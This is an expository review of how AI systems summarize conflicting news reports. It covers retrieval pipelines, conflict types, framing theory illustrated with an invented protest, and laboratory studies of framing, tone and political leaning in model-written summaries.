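# Faithfulness and framing when AI systems summarize conflicting news coverage

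## How AI systems make one summary from several news reports

News organizations that cover the same event often disagree about casualty figures, causes and who is to blame, and they leave out different details. Readers who wanted to compare the accounts used to open several articles. Many now read a single text that an AI system has written from those articles, leaving any comparison to the software. Researchers use the term "multi-document summarization" for writing one summary from several texts on the same subject. Such a summary is harder to judge than a summary of one article, because it can match one of its sources exactly while contradicting another.

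### The products

An AI assistant is a chatbot that answers questions, usually after searching the web. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more search queries, and may send narrower ones after the first results. The answer may include citations that link to its sources. A reply to a question about yesterday's court ruling can therefore draw on several outlets.

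AI search summaries work in much the same way but appear above or among ordinary search results without the user asking for them. The best known are Google's AI Overviews. In its guide for website owners, Google describes a "query fan-out", in which a model generates a set of related queries at once and the system retrieves pages from the search index to answer them. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) found AI Overviews for 51.5 percent of a representative set of real queries in December 2025. They were much less common for breaking news, appearing for 8.1 percent of trending queries and 4.8 percent of those that had begun trending within the past five days. They appeared for 93.8 percent of questions about what a given politician is known for.

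Browser tools usually start from a single page. Android Central's *Gemini's new Chrome shortcut instantly summarizes any page on Android* describes a button that summarizes whatever article is open. Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* explains that on a computer, the assistant reads the current tab by default, but the user can share up to 10 open tabs with it. Someone who shares four reports of one protest can therefore get a single summary of all four.

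Grouped phone notifications usually combine stories from a single outlet. Apple's *Use notifications on your iPhone or iPad* describes a group as the recent notifications from one app, which for a newspaper's own app means one newsroom. The known errors come from shortening the text. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* reports that late in 2024 Apple's software shortened three BBC alerts into one line that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering an insurance executive, had not shot himself. A New York Times report of an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister became "Netanyahu arrested". Apple switched off summaries for news apps in January 2025, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025), and restored them with iOS 26, according to 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence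 summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*. These cases are good evidence of how a short summary goes wrong, but not of how software handles outlets that disagree.

### From question to answer

Assistants and AI search summaries both rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes from pages that a search has just fetched. The system turns the question into a search, retrieves pages, selects passages, writes the answer and attaches citations. Each step can use only what the previous steps kept, so careful writing cannot make up for a report that the search missed.

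A summary can start to lose information at the query, because searches for "police attack protesters" and "protesters riot" will tend to find different reports of the same evening. Much smaller changes in wording also affect which sources are used. Grossman and colleagues made cosmetic edits to 200 queries, such as replacing "what is" with "what's". The AI Overview sources for the original and edited queries overlapped by 0.49, on a scale where 1 means identical ranked lists, compared with 0.69 when the same query was run twice. The wording of the summaries also changed.

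A user's mistaken belief can also steer the search. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models small collections of invented documents to search, and in some trials the user proposed a wrong answer at the start. This reduced the share of trials in which GPT-5.6 Luna found any counter-evidence by 55.5 percentage points, and reduced its accuracy by 43.5 points. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed on either measure, so the weakness depends on the model and is not inherent to searching.

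Retrieval determines which news outlets a summary can draw on. Publishers can block the crawlers that AI companies use, and in the data of Grossman and colleagues, Gemini cited none of 21 popular publishers that did so, including the BBC, CNN, Reuters and The New York Times. AI Overviews still had access to such sites but cited them less than ordinary search did. The number of sources also limits how many outlets' differing accounts an answer can represent. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) counted a median of 3 cited sources per answer from GPT-4o-mini (an older, small model) with web search, and an average of 7 in AI Overviews.

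*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how much depends on retrieving the right sources. The study put 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reporting to six chatbots over two weeks. More than 70 percent of the errors came from retrieving the wrong source or missing the relevant content. When a chatbot did find a correct source, it almost always extracted the correct answer. The chatbots also drew on noticeably different pools of outlets for the same events. Because each question had one right answer in one BBC article, the study measures whether a system finds a fact, but not whether it finds the people who dispute that fact, which is probably harder.

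Next the system selects passages, and in doing so it can create a false conflict or miss a real one. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) searched Google for "When did Toyota first come?" and got snippets with the dates 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles didn't contradict each other, because the dates referred to different events in the company's history. A model can also miss a real conflict by settling on the first source it reads. Xiao and Yu swapped the positions of two documents on a results page, one supporting the right answer and the other a wrong one. Nine of the ten models gave the wrong answer more often when the document supporting it came first, with increases of 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the researchers supplied all the evidence in full at the start, they detected an order effect in only one model. The documents were about 17 words long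 and described fictional people, so the size of these effects will not carry over to news articles, though the direction may well.

A model can open the document that supports the right answer and still answer wrongly. In the same trials, MiniMax M2.5 did this in 66 percent of the cases where it opened that document, while Opus 5 never did.

Some caution tends to get lost when the system writes the summary. Huang and colleagues found that tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5 percent of the text GPT-4o-mini wrote from memory, 1.5 percent of what it wrote after searching, and 1.0 percent of the text in AI Overviews. This compares systems with one another, so it doesn't show whether a summary dropped a particular reporter's "allegedly." More directly, they compared answers with the cited pages and found that the answers under-used social media posts and negatively framed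 sources, even when they cited them. Summaries can also leave out whole positions. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested "deep research" modes, which search at length and write long reports, on debate questions. It rated 54.7 percent of GPT-5's answers one-sided and 94.8 percent of Copilot's.

A model may write a sentence first and then cite whichever passage looks close enough, which researchers call post-rationalization. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) found this in up to 57 percent of citations, and *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found it in roughly one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. The cited page may still support the sentence, but when sources conflict, a citation chosen by resemblance can credit a hospital's figure to the page that carries a police statement. Google's *Find information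 in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that the summaries "can and will make mistakes" and tells users to check more than one place, so readers still have to compare the sources themselves.

### How reports conflict

Reports can differ over facts, such as how many people died or who was in the room. They can agree on the facts but differ over cause or blame. After a bridge collapse, for example, one newspaper may blame the flood and another the contractor. They can also differ in judgement, with one newspaper calling a prison sentence lenient and another calling it harsh. Finally, they can differ in what they mention. One report of a police shooting may include the dead man's criminal record, while another includes earlier complaints against the officer. The two reports don't contradict each other, but they leave readers with different stories because such choices are a large part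 of an outlet's frame, the selection and emphasis that suggest what the problem is and who caused it.

Some sources conflict only because they date from different times. *ConflictRAG* (2026) gives the example of a search on vitamin D that returns a 2010 guideline of 400 units and a 2020 guideline of 600 to 800. A summary that presented these as a disagreement would mislead. News reports often differ in the same way as a death toll rises. To tell which toll is newer, a system needs to know when each count was made, because an article published at midnight may repeat a figure from noon.

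Cattan and colleagues built these distinctions into a scheme that prescribes a response for each type. Where sources agree, the system should answer plainly. It should combine complementary information, present opposing opinions or research findings neutrally, prefer current information to outdated information, and disregard misinformation. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses the same categories. They fit news imperfectly. Two reports that mention different things without contradicting each other count as complementary, so the system should combine them. The result may be fuller than either report, but readers cannot tell from it that one newsroom left out what the other led with. A live dispute over a casualty figure also fits poorly, because neither number is out of date and nobody yet knows which is false. The safest treatment is to report both, as the scheme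 prescribes for opposing opinions.

### Faithfulness and accuracy

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its sources and accurate if it agrees with the facts. The summary "Netanyahu arrested" was neither, but summaries are often one without the other, as when they faithfully repeat a source's error.

Grossman and colleagues recorded a summary that was faithful to one of its sources but inaccurate. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview declared Paul the winner. It cited a Facebook post from a satirical sports account that had made the claim as a joke. The other pages it cited did not support the claim.

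A summary can also be accurate but unfaithful, as when it adds a true sentence of background that appears nowhere in the source. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by people with summaries by five models. On a set of science texts, the human summaries scored below the models' average when the researchers checked claims against the source text alone. The human scores recovered once the check drew on outside knowledge. Human writers add background on purpose more often than models do.

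While news is still disputed, people can usually test only whether a summary is faithful to its sources, not whether it is accurate. If officials are still arguing over a number, nobody can yet mark a summary wrong about it, but anyone with the articles can check whether the summary reports the argument. When two sources contradict each other, a summary can state both claims only by attributing each one, either by saying in the text who made it or by linking it to the page that carries it.

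### An invented protest

Suppose police and demonstrators clash at a protest and four outlets report it. At ten that night, the police say 3 people were injured and the hospital says 11, and neither withdraws its figure.

| Outlet | Injured | How it began | Judgement | Mentioned only here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left-leaning | 11, from the hospital | Police charged the crowd | Excessive force | A 15-year-old among the injured |
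| B, left-leaning | 11, from the hospital | Police charged the crowd | Excessive force | The march had a permit |
| C, centrist | 3 from police, 11 from the hospital | Each side blames the other | None | The city will hold an inquiry |
| D, right-leaning | 3, from police | Protesters threw bottles | A riot | Two damaged shops |

Outlets A and B together do not make the figure of 11 twice as credible, since both took it from the same hospital.

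Distortion means that a claim in the summary differs from the claim in its source. For example, "Police said 3 officers were injured" is a distortion because the police said 3 people were injured. The one changed word gives readers who know only the summary a different picture of the event.

Flattening blurs or drops the differences between sources so that they seem to agree, as in "Several people were injured when police and protesters clashed." All four newsrooms could accept that sentence, but it omits the conflicting injury counts of 3 and 11 and the disagreement over who started the clash.

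Merging combines parts of different sources into an account that no source gave. For example, "Police said 11 were injured" attributes another source's number to the police, so they appear to accept a figure they dispute.

One-sided selection presents one source's version as the whole story. An example is the summary "Three people were injured after protesters threw bottles at police," which is what outlet D reported. A summary based only on outlet A, which reported 11 injured and a police charge, would have the same fault.

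A checker who only confirms that each sentence has support somewhere in the four articles will pass both the flattened summary and the one-sided one. The checker may also pass the merged summary, if they look for the number and ignore who stated it. Cattan and colleagues found a similar gap in real systems. With an ordinary prompt, 90 to 98 percent of the factual sentences in the tested models' answers had support in the search results, but only 59 to 68 percent of the answers handled the type of conflict as the scheme requires.

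A summary that keeps the conflict might read: "Police said 3 people were injured; the hospital said 11. Outlets A and B report that police charged the crowd, and D reports that protesters threw bottles. C reports that each side blames the other." This is about four times as long as the flattened version but still leaves out the teenager, the permit, the inquiry and the shops.

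## What framing theory says a faithful summary must keep

Every summary leaves things out, as even the longest one of the invented protest did. Framing theory helps distinguish omissions that only shorten a story from those that change how readers interpret it. Scholars developed the theory by studying everyday situations, survey questions and newspapers, decades before AI assistants wrote summaries.

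### Frames in experience and in news

In *Frame Analysis*, Goffman (1974) used the term "frames" for the basic ways people make sense of what is going on around them. One kind, the "primary framework", gives meaning to things that would otherwise have none, so that a raised arm becomes a greeting or a call for a taxi. A "keying" gives a new meaning to something that already had one, as when two children who look as if they are fighting turn out to be playing. A "fabrication" creates a false impression of what is happening, as in a confidence trick.

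A summary can repeat a source's words but lose their keying, meaning whether they were meant seriously or as a joke, for example. This happened when an AI Overview presented a satirical account's joke about Jake Paul's fight as a real result.

Goffman's theory also covers what people ignore. In a later essay with the same title as Goffman's book, *Frame Analysis*, Zerubavel lists "disattention" as one of the book's three main themes, along with framing and keying. Theatregoers, for example, ignore the stagehand who moves a chair. Newspaper readers similarly overlook whatever a report gives them no reason to notice.

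Goffman wrote about experience in general, but a widely used definition of framing in news comes from Entman (1993), in *Framing*. To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", in a way that serves one or more of four functions: defining a problem, identifying its cause, judging it morally and recommending a remedy. Entman's example is American foreign news during the Cold War. A report would present a civil war abroad as a problem, name communist rebels as the cause, condemn their atheistic aggression and commend American support for the other side. Many frames don't perform all four functions. A single sentence can perform several of them, though many sentences perform none.

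"Salient" here means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A writer can make a point salient by placing it prominently, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol. Salience also depends on the reader's beliefs. Readers can miss a heavily stressed point, yet notice a single mention deep in an article because it fits what they already believe. Entman therefore warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone.

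This definition nearly describes what a summarizer does. Anyone who cuts four articles down to 60 words selects some aspects of the event and makes them more salient, and so frames it, whether or not they mean to. A summary can therefore match its source in every sentence and still carry a different frame. If outlet A had mentioned the hospital visits, the sentence "Eleven people, one of them 15, went to hospital after a protest" would be faithful to its report, but it would leave out A's whole point, that the police charged the crowd and used too much force.

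Entman treats such omissions as part of the frame, because readers who know of only one explanation can hardly weigh it against another. On this account, a faithful summary has to keep any problem, cause, judgement or remedy that a source gives, and show roughly how much the source emphasized each.

### Equivalence and emphasis

Researchers use "framing" for two effects that work differently. In equivalence framing, two descriptions carry the same information in different words. In the standard example, from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), students imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programs. One group of 152 read that program A would save 200 people, while program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two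 percent chose A.

Another group of 155 read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under program C, 400 people would die. Under program D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent chose C, although C and A describe the same outcome.

The two options in each pair also have equal expected results, since a third of 600 is 200 saved and two-thirds of 600 is 400 dead. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by how people value gains and losses. Each further life saved adds a little less value than the one before, so saving 200 for certain seems worth more than a one-third chance of saving 600. Each further death adds a little less pain, so 400 certain deaths seem worse than a two-thirds chance of 600. They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

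If a hospital reports that one patient in three died, a summary could say that two in three survived. A sentence-by-sentence check would not catch this kind of change because the summary is faithful and accurate, but readers might still react to it differently.

In emphasis framing, each description stresses different considerations, so the descriptions no longer carry the same information. Entman cites a survey finding by Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock that a majority of the public supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, but a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, give an example closer to the invented protest. One report of a large demonstration may focus on closed businesses and lost productivity, another on the need for more police,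 and another on the organizers' motives and the coming election.

Alonso del Barrio and colleagues also list framing by word choice, as when one outlet writes "refugees" and another writes "illegal aliens". This type falls between the other two. Both labels can refer to the same people, but they differ in meaning, so a summary that swaps one for the other changes more than the tone.

In the protest example, outlets A and D differ mostly in emphasis. A's injured 15-year-old and D's damaged shops are different facts, so a summarizer can't resolve the difference through careful wording alone. A summary of the disease problem can give both numbers, 200 saved and 400 dead, without losing anything, but a summary of the protest requires deciding which facts to include.

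### When readers meet both frames

Many early framing experiments showed each participant only one frame. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, objected that people usually hear more than one side in real political debate. One of their survey experiments asked whether a hate group should be able to hold a rally. Support was 85 percent when the question opened with the importance of free speech and 45 percent when it opened with the risk of violence. Other participants got both considerations, and their answers followed their own values more closely. Those who cared most about freedom tended to support the rally, and those who cared most about order tended to oppose it. An experiment on government spending for the poor had a similar result.

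In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested whether the strength of competing arguments matters. They had a separate group rate arguments for persuasiveness, then gave adults and students different mixtures of strong and weak arguments about a plan to limit urban growth or an extremist group's rally. A comparison group read no arguments. For the growth plan, protecting open space was a strong argument in favor, and economic cost was a strong argument against.

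Competition between arguments changed the effects of framing but did not remove them. A single strong argument moved opinion. Two strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled out, leaving average opinion close to that of the comparison group. When people saw a strong argument on one side and a weak one on the other, opinion moved toward the strong argument's side. Repeating a weak argument had little effect, and in some conditions weak arguments moved opinion away from the side they supported.

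Readers whose summary presents one frame will respond differently from readers whose summary presents two. Someone who used to read two newspapers and now reads a one-sided summary sees only one of the frames. Like the participants who saw only the free-speech question, that reader may not know that another question exists.

Chong and Druckman's results also suggest that a summary pairing one side's best argument with the other side's worst could move readers about as far as a one-sided text. This fault is harder to spot because a checker counting viewpoints would pass the summary.

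If two strong frames cancel out, leaving average opinion where it would have been with no frame, then readers of a summary that reports both frames may have the same average opinion as readers of one that strips both. Reader tests that compare only averages could therefore miss the difference between the summaries. Sniderman and Theriault's measure, how closely people's answers follow their values, is more likely to detect it.

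Opposing frames can even share their key words. *Value Poaching* (Nelson, Lecheler and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 503 participants about extreme anti-immigrant speech, in which supporters and opponents of the speech both appealed to free expression and democracy. To keep the frame, a summary of such a dispute that reports "concerns about free expression" must also say who thinks the speech serves free expression and who thinks the speech harms it, because the shared value alone doesn't identify either side's position.

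Druckman (2001) reviewed the evidence and concluded that, apart from some isolated cases of incompetence, citizens use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way. Hartman and Weber (2009) describe how the field had moved from assuming that the public simply follows the frames of politicians and the media to asking when framing works and when it fails. If Druckman is right, frames are partly useful information. When one newspaper describes an event as a policing failure and another describes it as a riot, readers learn something about the dispute that they would miss if a summary removed both descriptions.

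These participants answered survey questions or read short arguments that researchers had prepared. An AI answer to a question about last night's news is a different kind of text, so experiments with AI-written summaries are needed to show whether the effects carry over.

### Two reports of the protest

Entman's four functions give a way to compare the frames of outlets A and D.

| Function | Outlet A | Outlet D |
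|---|---|---|
| Problem | 11 people injured, one aged 15 | Disorder, with 3 people injured and two shops damaged |
| Cause | Police charged the crowd | Protesters threw bottles |
| Moral judgement | The police used excessive force | The protest was a riot |
| Remedy | None stated | None stated |

Neither outlet recommends anything, and under Entman's definition a frame doesn't have to. Readers will probably infer a recommendation themselves, discipline for the officers from one outlet's coverage and arrests from the other's. A summary that stated either recommendation would be adding to what the outlets said.

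Suppose a summary adopts A's frame: "Police charged a protest march with excessive force, injuring 11 people, one of them 15." Adding "the hospital said" before the number would attribute the figure to its source but still present the judgement that the force was excessive as fact. The summary has to attribute that judgement too.

A summary can adopt one side's frame and still include the other side's claims. An example is "Rioters threw bottles at police and damaged two shops. Some reports say police charged the crowd." This includes A's main claim, but it takes the problem, the cause and the judgement from D, and A's claim reads as an afterthought. Writing about journalists, Entman similarly distinguishes between including scattered opposing facts and challenging a dominant frame.

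A summary that strips both frames might read, "A protest ended in clashes. Police put the number of injured at 3, the hospital at 11." This improves on a flattened summary by keeping the conflicting figures, but it omits the causes and judgements, so readers cannot tell that the outlets disagree about anything except the number of injured.

Blending is harder to notice. "Police used excessive force to end a riot that began when protesters threw bottles" merges A's and D's frames into a position that no newsroom took. A never called the protest a riot, and D never called the force excessive. The sentence also sides with D on who started the violence, which the outlets dispute. Yet it seems fair because it criticizes both sides and each part of it comes from an article.

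A summary that reports both frames with attribution might read: "Outlet A reports that police charged the crowd and calls the force excessive. Outlet D reports that protesters threw bottles and calls the event a riot." Readers can now see who made which claim, but A's frame comes first, and placement is one way to make a point salient. No summary can avoid this entirely, because one frame has to come first.

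### Three standards for a good summary

Some people who agree on all of this want summaries to use neutral wording throughout. Their best evidence is the disease problem, where a change of wording alone cut support for the same program from 72 percent to 22 percent. If wording matters that much, a service that answers people of every political persuasion has good reason to avoid words that favor one side. Most people who ask what happened at a protest want to know about the protest, and may care little which newsroom called it a riot. Loaded words also take up space that a short summary could give to facts.

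The main objection is that an account written in neutral words can still be slanted. "Police and protesters clashed" suggests that both sides took part on similar terms, which is a claim about cause and blame that A and D would both reject. Entman makes the general point about journalists, who can follow every rule of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame that keeps most readers from making a balanced assessment. Voitl and Roth (2026), in *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News*, argue that with AI overviews the framing is also largely invisible to the user. Their advocacy essay has no measurements of its own on this point, but the claim is plausible because a reader who knows a newspaper's politics can allow for them, and a generated answer comes with no such warning.

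On another view, removing a source's frame misreports the source. If D calls the protest a riot and a summary of D calls it a demonstration, the summary has changed what D reported, just as if it had changed the number of injured. The argument is strongest when the user asks how outlets covered the event, because the user is asking about the frames. It also applies, though less strongly, to ordinary questions. In Sniderman and Theriault's experiments, people given both competing considerations gave answers closer to their own values, and a summary without frames gives readers neither.

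One objection to keeping frames is that it means passing on whatever the sources chose to say, including slurs and slogans. Entman observes that journalists often let the most skilful media manipulators impose their frames on the news, and a summary that preserved those frames would spread the manipulation further. Attribution reduces this problem but may not remove it. Chong and Druckman's strong arguments were strong because people found them persuasive, which doesn't guarantee that they were sound. It can also be hard in practice to tell whose frame it is. If D only quoted a police chief who called the protest a riot, "D calls it a riot" would be a distortion.

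A summary that reports rival frames side by side can also give weak evidence the same standing as strong evidence, which critics call false balance. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it. About 35 percent reported both views but stressed the human contribution, which by then was the position of most climate scientists. Even if each "balanced" article quoted its sources correctly, the coverage as a whole gave readers a wrong picture of how far scientists disagreed. An AI system that gave each view one attributed sentence would create the same false balance.

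Nobody can weigh the evidence on the night of the protest. Counting articles is a poor substitute, because several may rest on one source, as A and B do for the number of injured. Newsrooms can also all leave out the same option. Entman recalls that in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, the news offered two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war probably later. Political elites had tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so reporters did not treat it as newsworthy. A system that weighted views by how often they appeared would have left negotiation out. Evidence also does little to settle some judgements. Video might show who moved first at the protest, but people who accept the video can still disagree about how much force was too much.

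The three standards suit different parts of the same story. Neutral wording works best where two descriptions carry the same information, because the summarizer can give both or choose the plainer one without losing anything. Where outlets disagree about blame or judgement, attribution is safer, since any single wording favours one side or hides the disagreement. Where good evidence exists, a summary should report it. If a video came out the next morning showing that the police charged before anyone threw a bottle, continuing to present the two accounts as equals would be false balance. The summary could still report that D had blamed the protesters.

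In the scheme by Cattan and colleagues, the instruction to present opposing opinions neutrally could mean either restating both opinions in neutral words or reporting each in its own terms without taking sides. In a summary of the protest, readers would see the words "excessive force" and "riot" only under the second reading.

### Recognizing a frame

To apply any of these standards, people or software must agree on what a source's frame is. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues used a collection of immigration news articles that students had sorted into 15 categories, such as "economic" and "security and defense". The students first labelled articles alone, then discussed their differences in pairs until they agreed. The collection's creators cautioned that discarded labels were not necessarily wrong.

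Alonso del Barrio and colleagues then had ten people label ten of the texts and read the reasoning of Llama3-8B, a small open model, about the same texts. Participants rated the logic of the reasoning 4.1 out of 5 on average, and often found it sensible even when the model had chosen a different frame from theirs. This may be because many articles support more than one reading, or because a fluent argument is easy to accept. The researchers warn that the model's explanations can influence human judgement in subtle ways.

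Category labels can also miss the functions Entman describes. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues compare a headline about migrant workers demanding equal pay with one that blames unequal treatment for tensions at work. Both fall under "fairness and equality", but only the second names a cause. A summary could turn one into the other without changing the label. Counting positive and negative words has a similar weakness, in Entman's view, because it treats every word as equally prominent and ignores how the prominent ones fit together.

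Framing theory can describe how a summary might adopt, remove or blend its sources' frames, but finding out how often this happens requires counts from actual summaries, including automated audits that measure shifts towards neutral wording. These counts depend on someone first deciding what each source's frame was.

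## Laboratory tests of framing in summaries of single articles

Researchers who count changes of frame usually start with summaries of single articles. If a model given all four reports of the invented protest writes "clash", the word may come from outlet C's cautious wording or from the model's own habits. If it writes "clash" when given only the report from outlet D, which called the event a riot, the model itself dropped that judgement. Using a single article also excludes searching and source selection, so the test covers only the writing.

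Some researchers compare the summary with the article, others with a summary that a person wrote, and others with partisan summaries that the same model wrote on request. Only a comparison with the article can show that the model changed the frame.

### Model summaries and human summaries

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, asked whether models frame the news more often than people do. They used 27 models' summaries of BBC news articles from XSum, a collection that pairs each article with a one-sentence human summary. In the paper's 2026 revision, a jury of models labelled 15,499 examples as framed or not framed, and experts labelled 320 examples.

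The method comes from *Decoding News Narratives* (Pastorino, Sivakumar and Moosavi, 2024), which defines framing much as Entman does. By that definition, any summary frames its subject to some extent, but the jury has to answer yes or no.

Agreement on the labels reached a kappa of 0.616, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pastorino and Moosavi also calibrated the jury's counts, which limits every model's rate to between 16.3 and 77.8 percent. A model whose summaries the jury never flagged would still score 16.3 percent, so the rates are better for ranking models than as exact counts.

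In the 2025 analysis, models without extra training on news summaries produced framed text more often than people did in all six topic groups. Rates for both were highest in political news, and the human rate was lowest in health and science. Older, smaller models such as T5 and BART often fell below the human rate, while GPT, Llama, Cohere and Claude models tended to exceed it. Size alone doesn't explain this difference, because larger models within a family framed somewhat less. Training on XSum, a set of BBC summaries, lowered the rate by roughly 8 to 19 percentage points and made the models' summaries more like the BBC's.

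The jury saw only the summaries, so the results show more framing in the models' sentences but not whether the models added it. Suppose a BBC article takes a strong position on benefit cuts, and the model's summary keeps that position while the human summary omits it. The jury would find more framing in the model's summary, even though that summary is more faithful to the article.

Some of the labels are also debatable. Many readers would probably reverse the two labels in one of the paper's examples. The human summary, which said that tagging basking sharks off Scotland had given scientists "valuable insights", was labeled as not framed. GPT-3's summary reported only that several sharks had been tagged over three summers, but it was labeled as framed on the grounds that it made the tagging seem dangerous for the sharks.

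Human summaries are an unreliable standard of neutrality. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *P^3SUM*, used a classifier to label articles and their human summaries as left, center or right. The summary's label differed from the article's for 57 percent of the pairs in a collection from CNN and the Daily Mail, and for 60.8 percent in XSum, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. In XSum, 52 percent of the summaries moved right and 9 percent moved left. The classifier probably labels a single sentence differently from a full article, since BBC writers are unlikely to have shifted half their stories to the right. The same doubt applies to the paper's main finding, that models changed the political stance in more than half of their summaries.

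### Political leaning

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, compared models' ordinary summaries with their partisan ones. They collected 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models released in 2023 (LLaMA-7B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and PaLM 2) wrote an ordinary summary, a pro-Democratic one and a pro-Republican one of each article. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the ordinary summaries from the partisan ones, and calculated a "Polarization Index":

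Index = accuracy on ordinary versus Democratic − accuracy on ordinary versus Republican

A negative index means that the classifier had more trouble separating the ordinary summaries from the Democratic ones, presumably because they were more alike. For example, an accuracy of 60 percent for Democratic summaries and 63 percent for Republican ones would give an index of −3 points. The average index was −2.8 points. PaLM 2 had the largest gap, −9.5 points on guns, while Vicuna averaged very close to zero and leaned slightly Republican on guns and healthcare.

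These gaps come from weak classifiers. On abortion, their accuracy ranged from 52 to 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. More importantly, the index doesn't use the articles, so an ordinary summary may sound Democratic because the model slanted it or because the article was already slanted. An example in the short version that Vijay and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025 illustrates the problem. The model's ordinary summary of a story about hoax shooting calls to schools in New Mexico included a call for stricter gun laws, in nearly the same words as its pro-Democratic summary. The example doesn't include the article, so it doesn't show whether the model added this remedy, one of Entman's four functions, or took it from the article.

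The conference version also reports that the models' political vocabulary overlapped by an average of 55 percent for Democratic summaries and 52 percent for Republican ones. The researchers listed the 20 words that most distinguished each model's summaries for one party from its summaries for the other, then compared the lists. The reported averages include each list's perfect match with itself. Excluding those matches, the overlap was 40.5 percent for Democratic words and 36.7 percent for Republican ones. Different models therefore used partly similar words to imitate each party. The lists come only from deliberately partisan summaries, so the overlap isn't evidence that the models' ordinary summaries share a political vocabulary.

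Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, tested much newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all from 2025. Nine models first labelled 12,000 articles as left, center or right. The articles were split equally among the three categories, based on labels from AllSides, a service that rates the political leaning of news. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, matching 48 percent of the AllSides labels, compared with the third expected from guessing. The commercial models all chose "center" too often.

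The models then summarized 1,000 other articles in about 100 tokens each (roughly 75 words), with instructions to be faithful, centrist, left or right. Gemini 3 Pro labelled the summaries. The table gives the percentage that received the intended label. For faithful summaries, this was the label of the original article.

| Model | Faithful | Centrist | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6 | 97.4 | 84.5 | 61.3 |
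| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9 | 95.2 | 51.9 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5 | 95.2 | 64.4 | 52.7 |
| GPT-5 | 43.1 | 93.6 | 88.8 | 60.5 |
| Grok 4 | 44.2 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 83.4 |

The four smaller open models scored between 38 and 41 percent on faithful summaries, and none exceeded 17 percent on right-leaning ones. When a summary missed its target, Gemini usually labelled it center, which Kennedy and colleagues call "center-collapse". They suggest that cautious safety training may cause this pattern, but did not test the idea. Grok 4's scores at least show that a model can write summaries slanted in either direction when a user asks.

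Errors by the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, may account for much of the low scores for faithful summaries, which would otherwise suggest that models strip political frames. Gemini was one of the nine models under test, and it also overused the center label on full articles. Its kappa of 0.205 on the balanced sample of 12,000 means that it matched the AllSides label on about 47 percent of articles. It matched the label on 38 to 44 percent of summaries, so the drop that summarizing could explain is fairly small.

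### Changes of tone

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, compared the framing of each summary with that of its source. They use "framing" to mean only whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Four models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, two small Llama 3 models and Phi-3-mini) summarized 1,000 NPR and CNN interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the tone of both the sources and the summaries.

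The summaries changed the tone in 21.86 percent of cases, averaged across interviews and product reviews. For the interviews alone, the rate ranged from 21.9 percent for Llama 3 8B to 26.2 percent for Phi-3-mini. Hardly any summaries turned a positive interview negative or the reverse. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 13.1 percent of summaries made a positive or negative interview neutral, and 11.5 percent made a neutral one positive or negative. The other three models also removed tone more often than they added it, though for Llama 3 8B the difference was less than one percentage point.

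Some of these changes are probably labelling errors. GPT-4o-mini agreed with customers' star ratings on 92 percent of 500 Amazon reviews, but the researchers did not check it on news. If it mislabelled 8 percent of the sources and summaries, and its errors were independent, about 15 percent of the source-summary pairs would contain at least one wrong label.

Measuring tone also misses most of what a frame does. "Police charged the crowd" and "Protesters threw bottles" are about equally negative but blame different people, so a summary could swap one for the other and still pass this test. A summary could also fail because it dropped an angry quotation, even if it didn't change who is to blame.

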